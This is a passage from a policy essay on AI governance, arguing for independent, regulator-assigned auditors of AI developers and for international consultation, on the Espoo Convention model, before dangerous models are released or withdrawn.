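Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. There are only six signatories, so an auditor that worked for all of them would lose a sixth of this business if one client left. Even if such an auditor is honest, it has a reason to phrase bad news gently, and a company that dislikes the result can look for a more agreeable firm next year.

American accounting had the same problem. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but must do so through independent directors. The accord gives directors a role in reading the audits, and companies could easily extend that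 role to hiring the auditor, but nobody has yet been given the job of inspecting AI auditors.

Changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For some factories, auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. Rechecking would be harder for AI because the danger of a model is much harder to measure than pollution. But a regulator could still collect fees from developers and assign the auditors itself.

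That would require more than one or two competent auditors, and few people have the skills. The field is so small that one contributor to Carnegie's report on SB 53 has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor works for the California office that receives incident reports under the law. Such moves aren't improper, and they spread knowledge, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year isn't fully independent of it. A waiting period between the two jobs would help, though it might discourage good people from becoming auditors.

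Independent evaluators can do little without access. The METR staff who received "employee-like access" to Anthropic may learn more than an assigned auditor who sees only a finished report. A law could provide both independence and access by letting a regulator choose the auditor and requiring the developer to give that auditor access to the model, its training records and the staff who know them.

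### Consent across borders

Most of the people at risk have no say in the judgement, whoever makes it. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, but someone could use an American model to attack a hospital or release a pathogen anywhere. An American law would give only American voters some control over that risk.

Decisions to withdraw a model also affect people in other countries. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries lost tools they had been using for computer defence. When the department began to restore Mythos 5, it started with American organisations. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reports. Protecting those interests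 is an American official's job, but it means nobody in the process had to consider how release or withdrawal would affect a hospital in Kenya.

Other governments can only partly protect their people. The European Commission can order a model off the European market, but someone elsewhere could still use it to attack a European hospital. Europeans would lose the model's benefits but still face much of the risk.

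Giving every country a veto would block nearly every release, including ones that most of the world wanted. A more modest approach is the one used in environmental law. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project that could seriously harm a neighbour's environment, such as a nuclear plant, must notify the neighbour, consult it and take its comments into account, but the neighbour cannot veto the project. A similar agreement on AI could require governments to share test results with one another and give foreign institutes time to examine the most dangerous models before release.

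A country can be consulted about a release without consenting to it, and a country without a testing institute would gain little from a copy of the test results. A legal limit on the risk that a release may impose on people who don't benefit from it would protect them better. But the legislature of the country where the developer works would have to adopt that limit, and most of the people it protected couldn't vote there.
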